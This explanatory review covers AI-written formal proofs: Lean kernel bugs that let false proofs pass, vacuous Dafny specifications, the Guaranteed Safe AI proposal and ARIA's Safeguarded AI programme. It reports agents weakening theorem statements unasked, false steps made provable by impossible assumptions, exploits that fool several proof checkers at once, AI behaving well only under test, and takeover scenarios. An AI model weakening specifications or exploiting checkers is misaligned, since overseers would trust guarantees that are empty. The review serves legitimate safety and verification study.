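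The out-of-memory crash is a denial of service, since anyone who can send lean-zip an archive can stop it. It resulted from a missing specification, as the agents had proved nothing about the archive reader. If they had tried to prove that the reader never requests more bytes than the archive contains, the attempt would have failed and exposed the bug.

The overflow was in the trusted computing base. Lean's logic treats an array as a mathematical sequence and doesn't describe how the runtime allocates memory for it, so no theorem about lean-zip's Lean code could have revealed the bug. A size check in the archive reader would have protected lean-zip from this attack but left other Lean programs exposed. A proof about the compiled program, like those for xv6 and the 123 libraries, would have had to cover the runtime's allocation code too.

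### Bugs in the proof checker

Much of Lean is written in Lean, so a runtime bug can also affect how Lean reports proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a function that extracts part of a string. The bug made Lean 4.33.1 display a meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked, although the kernel was not at fault.

Other bugs reported in 2026 were in the kernel. A release note from Lean (2026), dated 22 July, describes one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of numbers. The disproof contained no placeholder, and Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check on certain data types. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the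 bug.

Comparator, the tool that the Lean Language Reference recommends for AI-generated proofs, could not prevent this because it relied on the same kernel. The usual protection is to recheck the proof with an independent kernel, since a false proof would then have to exploit a bug in each. But Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that nanoda made the check that the official kernel lacked. However, the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that the proof also exploited. nanoda's developer had already fixed that bug in the current version.

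Using several checkers helps less if they share code or design. For example, lean4lean had the same bug as the official Lean kernel because its developer had ported that part of the kernel's code. Users also cannot estimate the chance that two checkers will both accept a false proof by multiplying the chances of a bug in each, because someone looking for an exploit can search both for bugs that work together.

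Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is sceptical of independent checking. He knows of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he notes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, partly answers him: an OpenAI researcher had used a security model to find more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. The researcher was deliberately looking for bugs, so Paulson could still be right about proofs in ordinary use.

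Lean's developers have since added a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and proved under close human supervision that it is consistent, provided the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker that would let it accept a proof of a false statement. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect con-leche, so another of the four, con-ron, is a Rust version with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers or runtimes.

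These checks are practical for most projects. With eight processor threads, con-leche checks Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds. De Moura acknowledges that the current approach doesn't scale to the largest developments, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. But agents did weaken theorem statements unasked in the CertiRocq and CAPRI cases, so weakened statements are probably the greater risk in everyday work.

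Checking a proof with extra kernels can't reveal that its theorem is misstated. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a deliberately altered version of Goldbach's conjecture. The original conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version replaces the exact equation with subtraction on natural numbers, where 6 − 20 is 0, so the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks.

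### How often verified programs have empty specifications

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often programs pass a verifier without a useful specification. They worked with Dafny, which relies on an SMT solver, and took one benchmark and one method of testing specifications from research on Verus. They distinguish three levels at which verification can fail, illustrated here with a function that should return the largest number in a list:

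| Level | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the verifier accept the program? | Dafny can't prove that a loop finishes |
| B | Does the proof use the specification? | The specification defines "maximum", but the function's stated guarantees never mention it |
| C | Does the specification express what the user wanted? | The definition of "maximum" accepts any number from 0 up, so 0 is a valid answer for 5, 3, 7 |

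For level B, they wrote a program that looks for at least one postcondition, a condition on the function's result, that refers to something defined in the specification. They applied it to a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues ran this method with Claude Opus 4.7, ten times on each problem in three sets of programming exercises:

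| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that uses the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For about nine in ten accepted programs, Dafny checked properties such as termination but proved nothing about whether the answer was right. This probably reflects the prompt more than the model's ability, because the example in the prompt had no postcondition either. The bottom row also undercounts useful specifications. A postcondition such as "the result is twice x" is meaningful but fails the check because it doesn't refer to a separate definition.

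Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any program that fails at level B and translates the rest into Rust. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On VeriContest, the benchmark from Verus research, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the translation or the tests could explain some of these failures.

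A program can also be right while its specification is too weak. The researchers ran a check called Post2Exe on the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests. Post2Exe turns a postcondition into a program and tests whether that program accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Only 535 of the 1,316 (41%) passed this and the benchmark's other checks, including one on the assumptions about a function's input.

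The percentages are weak evidence about proof assistants, which use different languages and prompts. Level C failures can also occur in proof assistants, because Lean and Rocq would accept a faulty definition of "maximum" just as Dafny does. Level B failures take a different form there, because every theorem has an explicit statement but a program can contain functions that no theorem covers, such as lean-zip's archive reader.

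### Is specification now the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part of verification becomes deciding what to prove and about what. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but they give good examples.

A formal model of a program may fail to match the program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how etcd, a widely used database, implements Raft, a protocol that keeps servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which had little to do with etcd's code. Formal models written by leading LLMs scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real code. lean-zip avoids this problem because its program and proofs are written in the same language.

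The other danger is that the theorem isn't the intended one. In one test, researchers asked a model to translate a deliberately wrong step into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The model made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

Keles adds that readers used to have good reason to trust the word "verified". Verification took experts years, their reputations depended on it, and other researchers reviewed and built on the results. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than such review can cover. Keles wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling a whole system verified. For lean-zip, the claim would be that it can restore any data it compressed itself,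 up to a size limit.

A specification is usually much easier to review than the code. lean-zip's main theorem is only a few lines long, so a reader can see that it doesn't mention the zlib format. De Moura points out that a slow but obviously correct program can also serve as a specification. For example, one could specify "maximum" with a program that sorts the list and returns the last number, then prove that a faster program always gives the same answer.

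Specifications can also be tested before anyone relies on them. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 agents rewrote parts of the standard Python interpreter in Lean. The agents tested each rewritten function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work, and 4,071 functions have passed. The project also produced 418 bug reports for Python, about 55 of them involving crashes or corrupted memory. Tolmach and Klaus recommend comparing any formal model that can run with the real system in the same way.

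This reply is strongest for software such as compression libraries, which have short specifications and existing programs to test against. Review is harder for xv6, whose main theorem depends on thousands of lines of definitions. Keles also doubts that some software, such as user interfaces, has a single notion of correctness to specify.

Testing a specification also can't reveal a property that nobody thought to state. The fuzzers found the bug in lean-zip's archive reader because they ran the whole program, including the parts without theorems.

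## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI and what proof-writing models add to it

The theorems about lean-zip, xv6 and CompCert concern ordinary programs. Some researchers want comparable guarantees for AI systems that drive cars, diagnose patients or run power grids. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues grouped several such plans under one name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to warn of the technology's dangers.

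They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before a better theory of structures brought the rate below 0.4%.

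### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, has three parts besides the AI:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** proves that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. It may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

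The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier blocks any output it can't verify. While the system runs, a monitor compares the world model's predictions with what happens. If they diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose a proof shows that the AI stays safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then:

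```
probability of staying safe in reality  >=  (1 - ε)^n
```

The guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million, even though the proof is correct in both cases.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had made a more sweeping argument, that proof is the only path to controlling artificial general intelligence. However intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is cheap. People could therefore act on proofs from an AI they don't trust. (This also requires a sound checker, and Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026.)

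Under this plan, powerful hardware would not run any program without a proof that it complies with agreed safety rules. A terrorist group trying to make a virus would face this barrier at the AI that designs the virus, the data centre that runs the AI and the machine that synthesises the DNA.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful programs running under these rules won't be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Instead, a network would learn a task, and another tool would turn what it learned into ordinary code. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example where a tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add. A proof in Dafny then showed that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

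Both proposals rely on AI to write the proofs because people are too slow. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the "gargantuan effort" behind seL4. They divide the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving it correct. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI's help, and consider the last two steps the really hard ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training the proof writer only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the world and have little chance to seek power in it. However, general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, which know much about the world and can run commands on a computer, wrote the proofs for xv6. The proofs are just as trustworthy, but they were produced without the suggested protection against the proof writer itself.

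### A gateway written by an AI

Suppose a water company needs a gateway between the internet and the computers that control its pumps. It lets an AI write the program but will install it only with a proof that it meets a specification the company's engineers have approved:

```
For every packet p and every list A of approved keys:
  the gateway forwards p  if and only if
  p carries a valid signature from a key in A.
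```

The "only if" keeps strangers out. The "if" is there because a gateway that blocked every packet would otherwise satisfy the specification.

| Step | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Engineers approve the specification | The property and every definition it uses |
| The AI writes the program and proof | Nothing, since the later steps check them |
| A harness compares the theorem with the approved one | The harness |
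| The kernel checks the proof | The kernel |
| A compiler translates the program | The compiler and runtime, unless the proof covers the machine code |
| The company installs the program | The hardware, the list of keys, and the match between the installed program and the verified one |

This specification lets an attacker record a genuine packet that opens a valve and send it again the next day. The signature is still valid, so the gateway forwards the packet, as the theorem requires. The kernel could not detect this flaw, though a reviewer might have. The engineers have to add a rule that each packet works only once, and the AI has to write a new proof.

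In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, the proof assistant's kernel is the verifier. The world model consists of the machine model and assumptions about attackers, such as that they can't forge a signature. For ordinary software like this, people can usually write down both the world model and the property to be proved. But a machine model still needs testing, as the errors in the xv6 model showed.

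### Screening DNA orders

One of the proposal's examples is an AI that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may synthesise. A narrow specification would require the AI to refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens. This is a property of a program that compares text, so proving it is much like proving the gateway correct.

The ambitious specification requires the risk of harm from any approved sequence to stay below a set limit. It would cover a new virus that is not on any list, but it needs a definition of harm and a world model that predicts what a sequence can do in a living body. Vaccine developers work with pieces of dangerous viruses, so somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit.

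A better proof writer does not supply the world model or the definition of safety. If the world model wrongly represents a dangerous sequence as harmless, the proof writer will produce a valid proof that synthesising the sequence is safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that easily measured substitutes for harm tend to fail once a capable system optimises against them. Measuring similarity to known pathogens, for example, would make the problem tractable, but the system could find a harmful sequence that resembles none of them.

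They also expect AI to help with the world model and the specification. Language models could write world models as programs for experts to audit, or find cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. These tasks take a different skill from finding proofs, and there is no equivalent of the kernel to check the results. A kernel can reject a bad proof in seconds, whereas finding out that a model of the immune system is wrong takes experiments.

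Sometimes it helps to specify the whole system instead of the AI inside it. For a self-driving car, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can define exactly which images contain a pedestrian. A proof that the car avoids collisions still depends on an assumption about how often its vision system misses a pedestrian, and that assumption has to come from testing.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

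Dickson (2024) makes five objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The most basic is that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Carmakers also use formal methods on parts of their self-driving systems, but none provides a proof that its cars won't crash.

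Dickson interprets the proposal as guaranteeing a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the UK research programme built around these ideas, replies that it requires only a limit on the probability of harm. That is true of the 2024 paper, whose definition allows such limits, though Tegmark and Omohundro often write as if safety would be absolute. Allowing some risk doesn't remove the difficulty, because a proved limit of one in a million still depends on a world model at least that reliable.

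The next two objections are that the most serious threats are too complex to model and that nobody could collect the data to run the models. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, which was about as much as anyone could do at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A team at Google needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. Predicting whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people looks harder still, since anyone might read it.

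Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the complexity objection and gave three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI that could carry out a complicated plan to take over would need reliable predictions, so accurate world models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly.

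The third reply is a persuasive case for writing assumptions down, but it doesn't show how strong a guarantee would be. The second reply is weaker than it looks because a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. An AI's predictions could also be accurate but in a form that people can't read or check.

For human behaviour, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes describing a range of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them. If the range for a self-driving car includes people stepping into the road at any moment, the car can hardly move, but leaving this out means the proof doesn't cover some real accidents. When Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter asked how anyone could describe human psychology this way well enough to prove that an AI won't exploit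 it.

Omohundro replied to Dickson in the comments on the post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He added that physicists already have equations that cover everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models built on them. Other commenters disputed how much this helps. One pointed out that nobody has derived how water freezes from fundamental physics without using observations of water.

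Another commenter accepted that a program can carry a proof about its own behaviour, but asked how it could carry a proof that it harms nothing else. A harmless-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone's database server. To rule this out, the proof would have to describe every system the program might contact. This objection applies even to purely software systems, so a better understanding of biology wouldn't answer it.

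Omohundro replied that the aim was to protect infrastructure against attack. Verifying the database server is easier than verifying every program that might contact it. The commenters still objected that a hostile AI could build its own equipment somewhere out of reach. Omohundro agreed that this problem is "potentially huge".

Another commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, because the 2024 paper also proposes narrow properties, such as a synthesiser being unable to make certain pathogens. The criticism is fair, and the narrow properties are feasible. But the paper also lists the ambitious version of DNA screening, and even an AI to stabilise the climate, and Dickson's objections to those still apply.

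Dickson's fourth objection is that AI will help too late. Dickson expected AI to improve proof writing but saw little sign that it would help with modelling, where human experts had already spent millions of hours. Since then, agents have proved theorems about whole programs far faster than people could, so AI is already useful for ordinary software, where the models exist. The objection has held up well on modelling, because no comparable result exists for models of biology or society.

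The last objection is that it is hard to check whether a proof about a machine applies to the actual machine you are using. The machine may have a hidden fault, and a chatbot's user can't see what is running on the company's servers. Software on your own computer is easier to check, because you can compare the installed file byte by byte with the one in the theorem. Ammann's 2026 plan for the UK programme lists checking remote or physical systems among its unsolved problems.

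In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that proving DNA safe would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools for writing verified software but doesn't regard them as a substitute for work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that building only verified software would be uncompetitive, so others would build general AI anyway.

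### What the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, unrelated to the Iris agent Aria). Dalrymple designed it, and the original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and medicine. Success in those areas was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

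In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams were working on applications. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it. ARIA planned a single £18 million grant for a new organisation that would train specialised AI models for the programme.

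ARIA cancelled that grant in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went instead to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. ARIA later cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems too, but let the existing ones finish. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, was that the original plan had wrongly assumed high-risk AI would be kept from open release.

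Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May, Ammann (2026) writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has put £22 million into eight projects that use AI to verify production software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

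ARIA's call for these proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent red team that can see all of the team's work attacks it for a week. The last week is for reviewing the attack and choosing the next target. ARIA wants a red team because a specification may be incomplete or may leave out a realistic form of attack, as with the replayed packet at the water company.

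ARIA's stated reasons for turning away from physical systems are the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not a failure of the world models for those systems. The revised plan still names power grids and medical devices as later targets, but most of ARIA's new money for applications goes to the kind of problem that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds consider tractable.

### Kleppmann's prediction

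In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). His argument is mainly about cost. For most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and users bear much of the cost of bugs. If AI makes proofs cheap, they become worth writing for more software. AI also increases the need for proofs, because people can't carefully review all the code it writes. Kleppmann expected specialists to keep guiding the proofs at first, with full automation perhaps a few years away.

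The evidence from 2026, especially the low price of the xv6 proof, strongly supports the prediction about cost. Some tasks are now fully automated, such as proving the existing lemmas of the Iris library, but the xv6 researchers still had to guide their agents. Kleppmann also considered it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, but the Lean bugs of July 2026 showed that this was too optimistic.

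It is much less clear whether verification is becoming mainstream. Specialists directed most of the large projects of 2026, and Anthropic and Theorem chose the 123 libraries without requests for proofs from the libraries' own developers. Kleppmann expected specifications to become the main technical difficulty and culture to become the limit on adoption. His prediction about specifications has largely come true, as the empty specifications in Dafny programs show, but the one about culture is hard to test until ordinary developers have tools that work without a specialist.

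### What to verify first

Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and high-risk biological laboratories, then move to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. ARIA's more practical criteria favor a target that stands between attackers and something valuable, protects many other systems, has a property that people can state precisely, and has a realistic route into use. One of ARIA's examples is the part of an SSH server that handles messages from strangers. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer, and one bug in it can expose millions of machines.

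The argument for urgency is that AI now finds bugs faster than organisations can fix them. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month with AI's help, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers have also used Claude and GPT models to try to break into the water system of Monterrey, in Mexico. Galois works on verification and so has an interest in the conclusion, but it is right that attackers need only one bug that the defenders have missed. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* adds that defenders have to install each patch on systems that can't easily stop running.

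*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues for starting with small, widely used programs because the cost of proof seems to grow with the square of the code's length. Taking seL4 as the reference, with 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, the estimate is:

| Program | Lines of code | Person-years without AI | With AI ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 55,000 | 605 | about 60 |
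| SQLite, a database in most phones | 156,000 | about 4,900 | about 490 |
| Linux | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million |

The article's most plausible estimate is a speed-up of three to ten times over the next few years. The xv6 result suggests that this is too low. By the same rule, xv6's 6,657 lines would have taken almost nine person-years, but two researchers finished in 102 days. That is about 16 times as fast even if both worked on nothing else. The comparison is rough, because the seL4 and xv6 theorems guarantee different things and the rule itself is based on little data. If the rule holds, even a speed-up of 100 times would leave Linux out of reach.

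A proof is also no use until somebody installs the program. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, but few people use it. One reason is that applications written for its unverified rival, OpenSSL, would need rewriting. Operators of critical infrastructure are often reluctant to install even urgent patches. ARIA therefore favours components that, like the water company's gateway, fit in front of an existing system and leave it unchanged.

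Such a component stops only some attacks. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or tampering with suppliers. The gateway would still admit anyone who had talked an employee into handing over an approved key.
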